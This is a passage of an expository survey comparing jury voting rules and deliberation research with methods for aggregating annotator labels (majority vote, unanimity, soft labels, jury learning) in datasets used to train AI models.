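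But jurors may have different standards of proof. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe a jury of three in which two cautious jurors want to convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while the third wants to convict if at least one does. Suppose the third juror has evidence of innocence and the jury must be unanimous to convict. This juror's answer in the straw poll can change the verdict only if both of the others have evidence of guilt. In that case the third juror wants a conviction, and can get one by claiming to have evidence of guilt too.

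Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that uncertainty about the others' standards can make people honest under majority rule but not under unanimity. Under majority rule, a juror who falsely reports evidence of guilt may persuade two jurors with low standards to convict, even though all the real evidence points to innocence and the liar would want an acquittal. Under unanimity, the liar can prevent that conviction by voting "not guilty" at the end, so lying carries no risk.

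Even under majority rule, jurors report honestly only if they are uncertain enough about whether the others are cautious. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that everyone reports it truthfully only when each juror has a 43–57% chance of being cautious. If it is right 90% of the time, the range widens to 26–74%. The argument also assumes that nobody can check what a juror says. When jurors can prove what they know, for example by pointing to a passage in a transcript, unanimity can be the better rule in theory.

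Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is*, show more generally that when a group talks before voting, every quota from two votes to one less than the whole group allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. After talking, members can all vote for the agreed outcome, and under any of these quotas no one person can change the result by switching their vote. Under a single-vote or unanimity rule, one person can change the result, so these rules generally allow only some of the same outcomes. Two groups with different quotas may still settle on different outcomes, because the finding only covers which outcomes are possible. The finding also doesn't apply to annotators who vote without talking first, for whom Gerardi and Yariv show that different quotas can lead to different outcomes.

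### Ten votes in Louisiana

Real jurors can usually see how close they are to a verdict. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, argue that this changes their votes because people dislike leaving a group without a decision. They examined 1,960 jury outcomes from 1,044 Louisiana trials between 2011 and 2016, when ten of twelve votes were enough for either verdict. Exactly ten jurors voted to convict in 17% of the outcomes, and exactly nine in fewer than 1%.

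The large gap does not prove that jurors changed their votes to avoid a hung jury. A jury with ten votes can stop, while one with nine has to continue or hang. If jurors gradually move towards the majority as they talk, more juries will finish at ten than at nine even if nobody cares about reaching a verdict. Davenport and Winet's other figures also imply that most juries convicted with more than ten votes, since about 20% of the outcomes were convictions by eleven votes and about 55% were unanimous convictions.

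The sample may also contain too few hung juries. Convictions and acquittals make up 98.9% of it, which leaves about 1% for hung juries. In the newspaper count of Louisiana trials discussed earlier, 4.6% of juries hung under the same quota. Even if all of those juries had stopped at nine votes to convict, they would be far fewer than the juries that stopped at ten. Davenport and Winet advise caution because the strength of the evidence or the make-up of the juries could also explain the pattern.

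Their experiments isolate the effect better. In one, 261 participants each joined what they thought was a group of four judges. Another person had received a dollar and shared only 20 cents, and the group had to decide whether to fine that person 19 cents. Each participant learned that the other judges had voted 2–1 to punish. When three votes were enough, the participant could cast the deciding vote, and 60% voted to punish. When four were needed, the group could no longer reach a decision, so the case would pass to another group however the participant voted, and only 40% voted to punish.

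Since the participants saw the same votes in both conditions, being pivotal gave them no extra evidence about what the person deserved. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument therefore cannot explain the difference. The higher quota reduced votes to punish here because one more vote could no longer decide the outcome.

A third study with 1,633 participants used groups of twelve that needed ten, eleven or twelve votes to punish someone. When the group was one vote short, 60% of participants voted to punish, compared with 47% when it was two votes short. Pivotal participants also rated the person as more deserving of punishment, at 4.17 compared with 3.70 on a seven-point scale. Participants who gave their ratings before seeing the other votes showed no such difference. Some pivotal voters therefore seem to have changed their opinion as well as their vote.

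The effect did not appear for acquittals. When the others had voted 2–1 against punishment, 74% of participants with pivotal votes also voted against it, as did 73% of those whose votes were not pivotal. Davenport and Winet suggest that punishing someone feels like an act, while acquitting feels like declining to act. In a trivia game with prizes for correct answers, they found the effect for both answers. Most labels resemble trivia answers more than punishments, so annotators who could see a vote in progress might lean towards whichever label needed only one more vote.

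People may also expect blame for preventing a decision. In a fourth study, participants read about jurors who cast the last vote, and held a juror who caused a hung jury more responsible for the outcome than one who completed a conviction. The difference was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale under majority rule and 1.8 points under unanimity.

Davenport and Winet predicted that Louisiana's switch to unanimous verdicts would prevent fewer convictions than the old vote counts suggested, because jurors would vote differently under the new rule. The hung-jury rate stayed steady after the change, which fits their prediction but has other possible explanations.

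### Which of this applies to annotators

An annotator can vote strategically only if they know the quota, have some idea how the others will vote and care about the final label. Most annotators see one item after another, do not know how the developer will combine the votes and never learn the result. Changing the quota should not affect their votes, so the earlier calculations with fixed votes are a reasonable guide.

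The exceptions are mostly small or expert projects:

- **Tie-breakers.** An annotator whom the developer calls in after a 1–1 split knows that their vote will decide the label. This need not distort it, since two equally reliable votes on opposite sides cancel out and the third annotator can rely on their own judgment. But Davenport and Winet's results suggest that someone in this position may be reluctant to answer "unsure" and leave the item unresolved.
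- **Panels that meet.** Annotators who discuss their disagreements, as those for *AbstentionBench* did, know one another's votes and can feel pressure to finish. If they must agree before they move on, a holdout is in much the same position as the last juror in a unanimous jury.
- **Tools that display earlier labels.** Anderson and colleagues' sequential sessions suggest that people will often follow the labels they see, even against their own evidence.
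- **Annotators with a stake in the model.** Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse more requests, and who knows that one flag is enough, can flag every borderline case. In this case the annotator does not share the developer's aim, so choosing the most accurate quota will not make them honest.

The developer can remove most of these incentives by collecting every vote before any discussion and keeping the running count hidden. Davenport and Winet likewise recommend hiding votes and getting people to commit to their own votes. Tie-breakers don't need to know they are breaking a tie, because the item can appear in their queue like any other.

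Averaging the votes changes the incentives too. If the training target is a soft label, each of five votes shifts it by 20 percentage points regardless of the others, so no vote is decisive. But averaging numerical ratings encourages exaggeration. Suppose four annotators give a comment an average toxicity of 4 out of 10 and a fifth believes it deserves a 6. An honest rating from the fifth produces an average of 4.4, while a rating of 10 produces 5.2, which is closer to 6.

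### Paying annotators to agree

Annotators who know nothing about the quota may still have a reason to misreport if their pay or their place on the project depends on agreeing with the majority. Such schemes are meant to discourage careless work, but they also reward annotators for predicting how others will vote, which may differ from what they themselves believe.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from a 2001 study by Hung and Plott, which Anderson and colleagues summarise. Participants each had some private evidence and voted in turn on a question with a correct answer. They gave earlier votes more weight when the payments rewarded agreeing with the group than when the payments depended more on each person's own vote. Annotators who vote alone cannot copy earlier votes, but they can often guess which answer is more common.

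Suppose an annotator on a panel of five is rating the jokes that 60% of people find toxic. The annotator does not find them toxic but knows that most people do. If the project pays a bonus for matching the panel's majority and the other four vote honestly, an honest vote earns the bonus 52% of the time and a vote of "toxic" earns it 82% of the time. If everyone in the minority votes "toxic" to get the bonus, every panel votes 5–0. The soft label is then 1.0 instead of 0.6, and no quota, however high, will identify the jokes as disputed.

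Rewarding agreement also discourages annotators who notice what others miss. Suppose a comment quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and 90% of annotators wrongly call it toxic. Someone who reads it correctly and votes honestly will match the panel's majority only 5% of the time. Scoring votes against an expert's answer instead would reward that person. Developers can therefore check quality by mixing in items that experts have already labelled, as long as those items have clear answers and annotators cannot tell which ones they are.

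Screening has a similar effect even if everyone stays honest. On the jokes, annotators who find them toxic agree with their panel's majority 82% of the time, while annotators who don't find them toxic agree with it 52% of the time. A project that dismissed anyone whose agreement on these items was below 70% would eventually remove the whole minority, and the remaining annotators would be unanimous.

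A loose screen across all items is much safer. Suppose that such jokes make up 10% of the data and that everyone agrees with the majority on 95% of the other items. Overall agreement would then be 91% for the minority, 94% for the larger group, and only about 50% for someone who answers at random. A 70% cutoff would remove the person answering at random and keep both groups, but a 92% cutoff would also remove the minority, whose dissent the project may have wanted to record.

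## Does requiring agreement protect minority voices?

Under a unanimity rule, a single dissenter can stop a decision. People who defend the rule usually also expect the majority to listen to dissenters because it needs their votes. US Supreme Court justices disagreed about this in *Johnson v. Louisiana*, one of the two 1972 cases that upheld non-unanimous convictions.

Diamond and colleagues recount that Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that jurors who felt responsible for a defendant's liberty would listen to dissenters even when they did not need their votes, and would outvote them only once discussion had stopped changing minds. Justice William Douglas predicted in dissent that jurors would stop arguing as soon as they had enough votes, and that anything they then said to the minority might be mere "polite and academic conversation". In an earlier survey of juries, the side that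 was behind on the first vote eventually won in about one case in ten. Douglas thought requiring fewer votes could prevent such reversals.

### What jurors do once they have enough votes

For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington had 69 mock juries decide the same criminal case. They randomly assigned each twelve-person jury a quota of eight, ten or twelve votes for a verdict. Juries that didn't have to be unanimous were more likely to vote within the first ten minutes, and they kept voting until they had a verdict. Juries that had to be unanimous tended to discuss the evidence before voting. According to Hans, Gastil and Feller's *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (2014), these juries also brought up more facts, corrected more errors and did more to encourage jurors with minority views to take part.

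These results support Douglas, but mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and they might listen more carefully in a real case. Diamond and colleagues could check this because the Arizona Supreme Court let them film the deliberations of 50 civil juries between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and their clients were less willing, so the researchers filmed only 22% of the eligible trials.

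Of the 50 juries, 33 reached unanimous verdicts, 16 ended with at least one holdout and one hung. Many juries behaved as White had expected. In one car accident case, seven jurors had agreed on a modest award and knew they could stop. They kept arguing with the eighth, who wanted a larger sum, and applauded when she joined them. In five of the unanimous juries, nobody mentioned the quota, and in eight others it came up only while the jurors were signing the verdict.

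In the other 37 juries, someone mentioned the quota before the verdict, in 12 of them within ten minutes. One foreperson opened the first vote by saying "we don't have to sit here and argue with one person". On another jury, the foreperson asked a court officer whether the lone dissenter could go home. When the officer said no, the foreperson told the dissenter, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you". The dissenter spoke only occasionally after that, and the others divided the blame for the accident without him.

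Juries that ended with holdouts were twice as likely to mention the quota early (6 of 16) as unanimous ones (6 of 33). Thinking about the quota may discourage jurors from settling their differences, but jurors who can already see a disagreement also have more reason to bring up the quota. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

Some jurors with minority views kept quiet. One foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed it on behalf of the whole jury, explaining that "all they need is six of you". The signature made the verdict look unanimous. Some verdicts counted as unanimous may therefore have had dissenters.

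Jurors also disagreed about whether someone who had lost the vote on liability should help set the damages. On one jury, a member of the majority accused an outvoted juror of trying to sway the amount, and the outvoted juror replied that he was still part of the panel. Annotation projects face a similar question if they ask whether a comment is harmful and then how harmful it is. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment harmful and each rate it 6 out of 10, while the other two would give it 0. The average is 6 if only the majority's ratings count and 3.6 if all five do.

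After the trials, jurors rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Holdouts | Majority on juries with holdouts | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the other jurors | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The jurors who outvoted the holdouts also thought their juries were less thorough than jurors on unanimous juries thought theirs were. Losing the vote may explain why the holdouts gave low ratings, but it can't explain the majority's view.

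All 50 juries worked under the same quota, however, and none was required to be unanimous. The study compares juries by how they ended, and people who agreed from the start may simply have had a more pleasant discussion. This explanation is less likely because the groups of jurors did not differ in how close or difficult they thought their cases were, and because Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern of ratings when they assigned quotas at random.

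### Were the holdouts unreasonable?

The Arizona holdouts offer little support for Justice Lewis Powell's argument in *Johnson* that a lower quota stops an irrational juror from blocking a verdict. They did not differ significantly from other jurors in age, gender, race, education or type of occupation, and they spoke about as much. Diamond and colleagues found no case in which a holdout's position rested on misremembered evidence or a misunderstanding of the law. Most disputes were about which witnesses to believe.

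In one case, the holdout understood the law better than the majority. The majority thought a property owner was not liable for an injury because he had not believed the site was dangerous. The holdout correctly argued that the owner's belief was irrelevant if the site was dangerous. The jurors stopped discussing the point when a vote showed that the majority had enough votes. If they had needed the holdout's vote, they might have asked the judge.

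The judges wrote down how they would have decided each case while the jury was still deliberating. Diamond and colleagues could compare the judge's answer with the jury's in 14 of the cases with holdouts. The judge sided with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it about 80% of the time. This suggests that the holdouts' cases were open to reasonable doubt, though it doesn't show that the holdouts were right, since judges make mistakes too. It also suggests that a developer who assumes every lone dissenter is careless would often be mistaken.

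A unanimity rule would probably have changed few of these verdicts. Civil juries that must be unanimous rarely hang. The rate was 0.8% in federal courts between 1980 and 1997, and 2.7% in Delaware in the late 1990s. Yet 32% of the Arizona juries, which did not have to be unanimous, ended with holdouts. So when the law requires unanimity, most people who would otherwise have held out either persuade the rest or give way. Diamond and colleagues expect that the majority would usually have prevailed, which means the rule gives dissenters a longer hearing much more often than it changes the verdict in their favor.

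Giving the minority a hearing may have value of its own. Hans and colleagues compared civil jurors' voting records before and after their service. Jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict were more likely to vote in later elections, even after accounting for how often they had voted before. But the decision rules were not assigned at random, so other differences between courts or cases could explain the result.

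### Who speaks under each rule

Minorities include not only dissenters but also people who are outnumbered because of who they are, whatever they think about the question. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested whether the voting rule affects how much such people speak. They assigned 470 volunteers to 94 groups of five and randomly varied both the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimity.

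The volunteers knew they would later earn money from a task. Each group first had to choose a fair way to redistribute its members' earnings, for example by guaranteeing everyone a minimum or by letting people keep what they earned. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person separately to measure speaking time, and afterwards asked everyone in private who had been the most influential.

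If everyone in a group of five speaks equally, each person has 20% of the speaking time. The table shows the actual averages in mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Majority: each woman | Majority: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 20.5% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |

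The better rule for women depended on how many women were in the group. In groups with one or two women, men spoke significantly more than women under majority rule but not under unanimity. In groups with three women, men spoke significantly more under both rules, although Karpowitz and colleagues had expected majority rule to help women in these groups. In groups with four women and one man, men spoke significantly more only under unanimity.

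A lone man also spoke more under unanimity, with 29% of the speaking time compared with 18% under majority rule. Unanimity strengthens whoever is outnumbered, including people who already tend to speak more than their share.

Perceived influence followed the same pattern. In groups with one or two women, a woman received the most votes for influence (alone or in a tie) 25% of the time under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. If influence had matched the share of women in these groups, the figure would have been about 28%. In groups with three or four women, a woman came first 53% of the time under unanimity and 73% under majority rule, compared with about 70% if influence had matched their share. No lone woman in a majority-rule group came first. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the combined effect of the rule and the number of women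 on influence.

Most of the benefit of unanimity for outnumbered women comes from groups with a lone woman, where the gap in speaking time was 2.6 percentage points under unanimity and 8.8 under majority rule. With two women, the gap was 4.0 points under unanimity and 5.6 under majority rule. These figures are imprecise because each combination of rule and number of women had only six to ten groups. All the volunteers were non-Hispanic white people, and they were discussing money and politics, subjects on which people often assume that men know more. The results could differ for other minorities or topics.

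*Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, 2014), a later analysis of the same recordings, suggests how the rule has this effect. It classified interruptions as positive if they supported the speaker and negative if they objected or changed the subject. According to the researchers' statistical model, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative in majority-rule groups with the fewest women. The figure was much lower when the group had to be unanimous, and it fell below 20% in majority-rule groups with four women. Interruptions of men did not vary in this way.

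In one majority-rule group with two women, a man said he talked too much and offered a woman the floor, then cut her off twice within 25 seconds. Such interruptions seem to affect women's influence, since women who received a larger share of negative interruptions also received fewer votes as the most influential member.

The main difference was a lack of encouragement. Outnumbered women under majority rule received supportive interruptions at 40% of the rate that the men in their groups did, while the rate of negative interruptions did not change significantly. These classifications are rough, because two coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether an interruption was negative.

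The rule also influenced what people talked about. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) counted references to children, families and people in need, which surveys show women prioritize more than men do. Women raised these subjects more often in groups with more women, mainly under majority rule, and those groups also chose more generous support for the poor. Unanimity reduced some of the disadvantages of being outnumbered.

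### Blocking a label without being heard

In all these studies, a higher quota helped minorities by changing the discussion, but annotators usually don't discuss their labels. When they vote separately under a unanimity rule, a dissenter can block a label, but the other annotators never learn why the dissenter disagreed, or even that anyone did.

What happens to the blocked item then matters more than the veto. Suppose that 20% of annotators recognise a certain coded insult and vote "harmful", while the other 80% see nothing wrong with it. Random panels of five judge many comments that contain it, and everyone votes alone:

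| Treatment | Comments with a label | Share of those labels that say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 100% | 20% (average probability) |
| Majority | 100% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity, with split items dropped | 33% | 0.1% |
| Single-flag rule for "harmful" | 100% | 67% |

Under unanimity, annotators who recognise the insult prevent 67% of the comments from being labelled "harmless". If the developer drops those comments, almost every remaining comment was labelled by a panel on which nobody recognised the insult, so the dissenters' view nearly disappears from the data even though they blocked the label.

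*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority voting silences minority views and that standard measures of agreement reward projects for removing dissenting annotators or labels. The same criticism applies to a unanimity filter.

If the panel could discuss a comment, one annotator might explain what the insult means and change four votes. On 67% of the panels, at least one person recognises the insult, so if those who recognise it always persuaded the others, 67% of the comments would be labelled "harmful". If the smaller side always gave way, 5.8% would be, the same as under majority rule. Every panel would end up unanimous in both cases. Discussion therefore gives the minority a chance to persuade the others, which separate votes do not, but a developer who sees only the final votes can't tell whether the minority was heard.

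Annotators can learn each other's reasons without meeting. In a system that Drapeau and colleagues designed, annotators wrote a justification for each answer, read a counterargument from someone who had answered differently, and could then change their answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports that this improved accuracy compared with independent votes. A developer could use a similar process for blocked items only, which would cost much less than discussing every item.

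### What annotators settle by talking

Schaekermann and colleagues studied live discussion among annotators. They recruited 316 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to discuss two kinds of question. One was whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The other was whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, for which annotators had a written definition. The procedure had four stages:

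1. Each annotator labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence.
2. The system formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their answers in a text chat under invented names.
3. After a second round of chat, each person privately chose a final answer. The options were the two labels and "irresolvable".
4. The annotators saw one another's final answers and said why they had or hadn't agreed.

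The groups did not have to reach agreement. Annotators chose between two labels, and the researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group finally chose the same one. Some annotators dropped out, which left 206 groups with a two-to-one split and 102 with one person on each side.

The researchers' statistical model shows which disagreements were harder to resolve. In the table, odds of 0.5 would mean that the odds of agreement were half as high as in the comparison group:

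| Group | Compared with | Odds of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone thinks the answer is a matter of taste | Nobody thinks so | 0.12 |
| Everyone sees contradictory evidence in the text | Nobody does | 0.23 |
| Everyone thinks people define the category differently | Nobody thinks so | 0.23 |
| All members write equally much | One member writes almost nothing | 0.23 |
| Two against one | One against one | 0.51 |

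The first three results fit the distinction between mistakes, ambiguity and differences of value. Annotators said they had settled disagreements by pointing out overlooked details, giving examples or going back to the definition. They said discussion helped less when the text supported more than one reading or the answer depended on taste. But they gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be more likely to conclude that the question is subjective.

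A third person may make agreement harder simply because three people have to choose the same label instead of two. More worryingly, groups agreed more often when one member did most of the writing. That member might have had a convincing argument, or the others might have given up. In groups whose members wrote similar amounts, they may also have done so because they had a real dispute and nobody would yield.

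The private final vote and the "irresolvable" option reduced the pressure to conform, but the payments may have encouraged people to give way. Annotators could earn a 50-cent bonus for each disagreement that ended with everyone in the group choosing the correct answer. Suppose a dissenter was 70% sure of being right but could see that the other two would not change their answer. Holding out would earn no bonus, while joining them would give a 30% chance of one.

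Recent annotation projects also use discussion, usually to produce a single label. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a note that corrected or added context to one social media post also applied to another post. They disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs and then resolved every disagreement by talking. The sources of disagreement were:

- reading or attention errors, such as missing a keyword (13 pairs)
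- whether the post made a factual claim or merely expressed an opinion (14 pairs)
- other ambiguities, such as which event or period the post referred to (21 pairs)

Only the first group, 27% of the disagreements, are plain mistakes that a second look should fix. The two annotators also settled the other 35 disagreements, but a different pair might have settled some of them the other way. The final labels for these items look just as certain as the labels both annotators agreed on from the start.

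In this project, discussion did not simply favour the more common answer. Each annotator had separately judged that the note applied to about three-quarters of the pairs. Discussion produced 135 "applies" labels, whereas treating every disagreement as "applies" would have produced 165 and treating every one as "does not apply" would have produced 117. If the annotators left the labels they already agreed on unchanged, they decided that the note applied to only 18 of the 48 disputed pairs.

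In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discuss each disagreement live, and a senior researcher decides if they can't agree. Neither annotator can block a label, but each can try to persuade the other. In the third stage, three annotators vote instead. The majority wins, and the senior researcher decides only the 4.2% of items on which all three gave different answers. An annotator outvoted two to one has no chance to explain their answer.

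After discussing labels, people may want less disagreement. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), students labelled images of skin lesions in groups. Most said discussion had helped them understand why people choose different labels, and most accepted that personal interpretation affects labelling. Several still asked for clearer guidelines and calibration to make the labels more consistent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends recording and analysing disagreements that arise from people's beliefs and experiences instead of resolving them.

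A developer who wants discussion without losing such disagreements can keep each annotator's first vote, their reasons and a private final vote. Comparing the votes shows who changed sides, but not why. To find out why, the developer could show the written arguments to new annotators without revealing how many people supported each side. If the arguments also change the new annotators' minds, the dissenters on the first panel were probably persuaded. If the arguments have little effect, the dissenters more likely gave way to the majority, and their first votes are the better record of what they thought.

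## Does it matter more who is on the panel than how many must agree?

A quota counts only the panel's votes. Suppose that only one group, a tenth of all annotators, recognises the coded insult from the earlier example and votes "harmful". The chance that a random panel of five includes nobody from this group is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Such a panel votes 5–0 for "harmless", so the comment gets that label under every rule, including unanimity and the single-flag rule. The group has a majority on fewer than 1% of panels.

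A developer who relies on chance needs a panel of 29 to have a 95% probability of including at least one member. Reserving a seat guarantees it with a panel of five, but the quota determines whether that seat has any effect. The table shows how many of the five seats the group needs if its members all vote against everyone else:

| Rule | Seats needed to prevent "harmless" | Seats needed to get "harmful" |
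|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 2 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 5 |
| Single flag for "harmful" | 1 | 1 |

Who is on the panel matters first, because no voting threshold can add a view that nobody on the panel holds. But a group with one or two seats has power only if the rule gives power to one or two votes. If annotators disagree only because they make random mistakes, it doesn't matter which equally careful people the developer picks.

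People with different backgrounds often give different labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. *The Consensus Trap* cites a study in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech that targeted their own race.

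Some people never get a vote. According to the same review, about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and most annotation tasks don't work on one. It also cites a finding that 42% of experiments dropped small demographic categories before analysis.

### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to let a developer choose the panel after the votes are in. It works much like a system that recommends films by predicting what each viewer will like:

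1. Collect ordinary votes and ask the annotators about characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has labelled. The model uses the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's groups, so it can learn how a person differs from others in the same group.
3. Assign the seats on a jury, usually twelve. The developer might give six to women and six to men, or reserve one for a Black woman.
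4. Draw many juries at random from the annotators who fit the seats, and predict every juror's answer.
5. Take a majority vote within each jury for a yes-or-no question, or the mean for a rating. Report the result of the median jury, along with how often other juries disagreed.

Who sits on the panel can depend on the comment being judged. In one of the paper's examples, a news-sharing site gives four of the twelve seats to the group that an article concerns, such as women for an article about women's rights. The system can also search for the smallest change to the panel's makeup that would reverse a verdict.

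Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 new comments from their toxicity dataset, where ratings run from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which gives the same prediction for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. The gain was largest for Black annotators, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

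### What happened when moderators chose the jury

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, then designed juries of twelve for an imaginary platform. Gordon and colleagues analysed 16 of these juries, leaving out two whose designers had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". The average panel in the original data was 74% White, whereas the moderators gave about three-quarters of their seats to people who were not White. They also gave non-binary people 31.5 times as much representation as the original panels did.

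Jury learning predicted the chosen jurors' individual ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. The median verdict of 100 sampled juries differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators had disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where the verdicts differed and 37.2% of the time on the others, so the verdicts differed more often where people were already divided.

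Some of the 13.6% may come from better predictions, although it is often taken as the effect of changing the jury, as in *The Consensus Trap*. The comparison changes the model as well as the seats, and jury learning also predicted the average rating of ten actual annotators better than the standard classifier did (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), with no change in who they were. Separating the two effects would require running jury learning with the dataset's original mix of annotators and comparing those verdicts with those of the moderators' juries.

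### Adding a quota to the jury

Jury learning changes who is on the panel, but it keeps majority voting for yes-or-no questions. Reporting the median jury's verdict makes the majority even more likely to prevail. If 60% of people find a joke toxic, about two-thirds of twelve-person juries drawn from the whole population will vote "toxic", and the rest will tie or vote the other way. A single jury will therefore sometimes side with the minority, but the median of 100 juries almost never will.

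Averaging ratings can help a minority with strong views. If four of twelve jurors rate a comment 2 and the other eight rate it 0.6, the mean is 1.07, which is above the paper's cutoff of 1 for "toxic". If the same jurors voted yes or no, the four would lose eight to four.

A quota would be easy to add, since the system already predicts every vote. On the news-sharing site, four women who all find a comment toxic lose 8–4 under majority rule. If a label needed nine votes, the jury would deadlock, and the developer would learn that the group the article is about objects to the comment. In general, a group that votes together can block a label if the other jurors are too few to meet the quota. On the jokes, only 23% of juries would reach nine votes for "toxic", so the median jury would deadlock too.

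The share of juries that agree is a poor substitute for a quota. If 80% of potential jurors find a comment toxic, 98% of juries will vote "toxic" by majority. That looks close to consensus, although one potential juror in five disagrees.

### Other models of individual annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had already modelled annotators separately, without using their demographic groups. They compared three designs:

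- **Ensemble:** a separate model for each annotator.
- **Multi-label:** one model that outputs a list of answers, one per annotator.
- **Multi-task:** one model whose shared layers process the text, with a separate final layer for each annotator.

In all three designs, the final label is the majority of the predicted votes. The researchers tested the designs on hate speech and six emotions. On all seven tasks, the multi-task model did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Its predicted votes also split most often on the items where the annotators had disagreed, and these splits indicated disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

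Predicting every annotator's vote makes labels more consistent. In the hate speech data, 18 annotators shared 27,665 posts, with about three annotators per post. Suppose seven of the 18 consider a certain phrase hateful. A random panel of three will then label a post with that phrase as hateful by majority vote 33% of the time. If the model predicts all 18 votes, the result is always 11–7 against "hateful", so the label no longer depends on who is on the panel, but the seven are always outvoted.

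Later studies have partly supported this approach. *QuMAB* (2025) removed some of the votes from its test data and found that predicting each annotator's vote before taking a majority gave more accurate labels than taking a majority of the remaining votes. The results in *Perspectives in Play* look less favourable. It compared an ensemble, majority labels and soft labels on four tasks with two language models. The ensemble had a higher macro-F1 score than majority labels only for stance detection (identifying the position a text takes on an issue). Soft labels scored best in seven of the eight comparisons.

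However, the ensemble's scores for hate speech and abusive language match those of a model that never predicts either. The experiment is therefore more informative about training on rare categories than about modelling annotators. *Perspectives in Play* also did not test the multi-task design.

A separate layer for each annotator becomes impractical when thousands of annotators each label a few items. Xu and Jurgens explain that newer models, including jury learning, avoid this by representing all annotators in a shared space. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that selects among several specialised parts, based partly on the annotator's demographic groups.

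They compared it with their own version of jury learning on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity, the dataset on which Gordon and colleagues had demonstrated it. The new model predicted toxicity ratings best for every demographic group. One possible reason for jury learning's poor result is that it relies on information about individual annotators, and only 40% of the annotators overlapped between the training and test data for toxicity, compared with at least 85% for the other datasets.

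The new model did worse than a language model on a dataset of safety ratings, where demographic groups explained little of the disagreement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that telling a language model an annotator's gender, age, race and education during training did not significantly improve its predictions, while training it on that person's own labels improved them by a relatively large margin. Gordon and colleagues similarly found that including annotators' individual identities reduced the error about twice as much as including their demographic groups.

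A few labels may be enough to learn someone's views. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts gave much better predictions than a general model.

### Is majority voting a source of demographic bias?

*The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". It includes no experiment of its own. Its most specific claim is that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. It cites two sources for this, the jury learning paper and *NLPositionality*, a 2023 study of design biases in datasets and models.

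The jury learning paper supports only part of this claim. Most of its annotators were White, and the standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for White ones (0.87). But it was as accurate for Hispanic annotators as for White ones, and slightly more accurate for Asian annotators (0.83). Women outnumbered men in the test data, and the classifier predicted women's ratings better than men's (an error of 0.86 against 0.94). The paper does not compare annotators from different countries, so it cannot show a Western bias.

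These figures also do not separate the effects of the voting rule from those of recruitment. If 74% of annotators are White, soft labels will mostly reflect White annotators' views too. Majority voting makes the imbalance worse when groups disagree, but replacing it would not make the panel more diverse.

Oesterling and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and found each demographic group's majority label. They then learned simple rules that predicted when each group would call a response unsafe. For most groups, some of these rules identified responses that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

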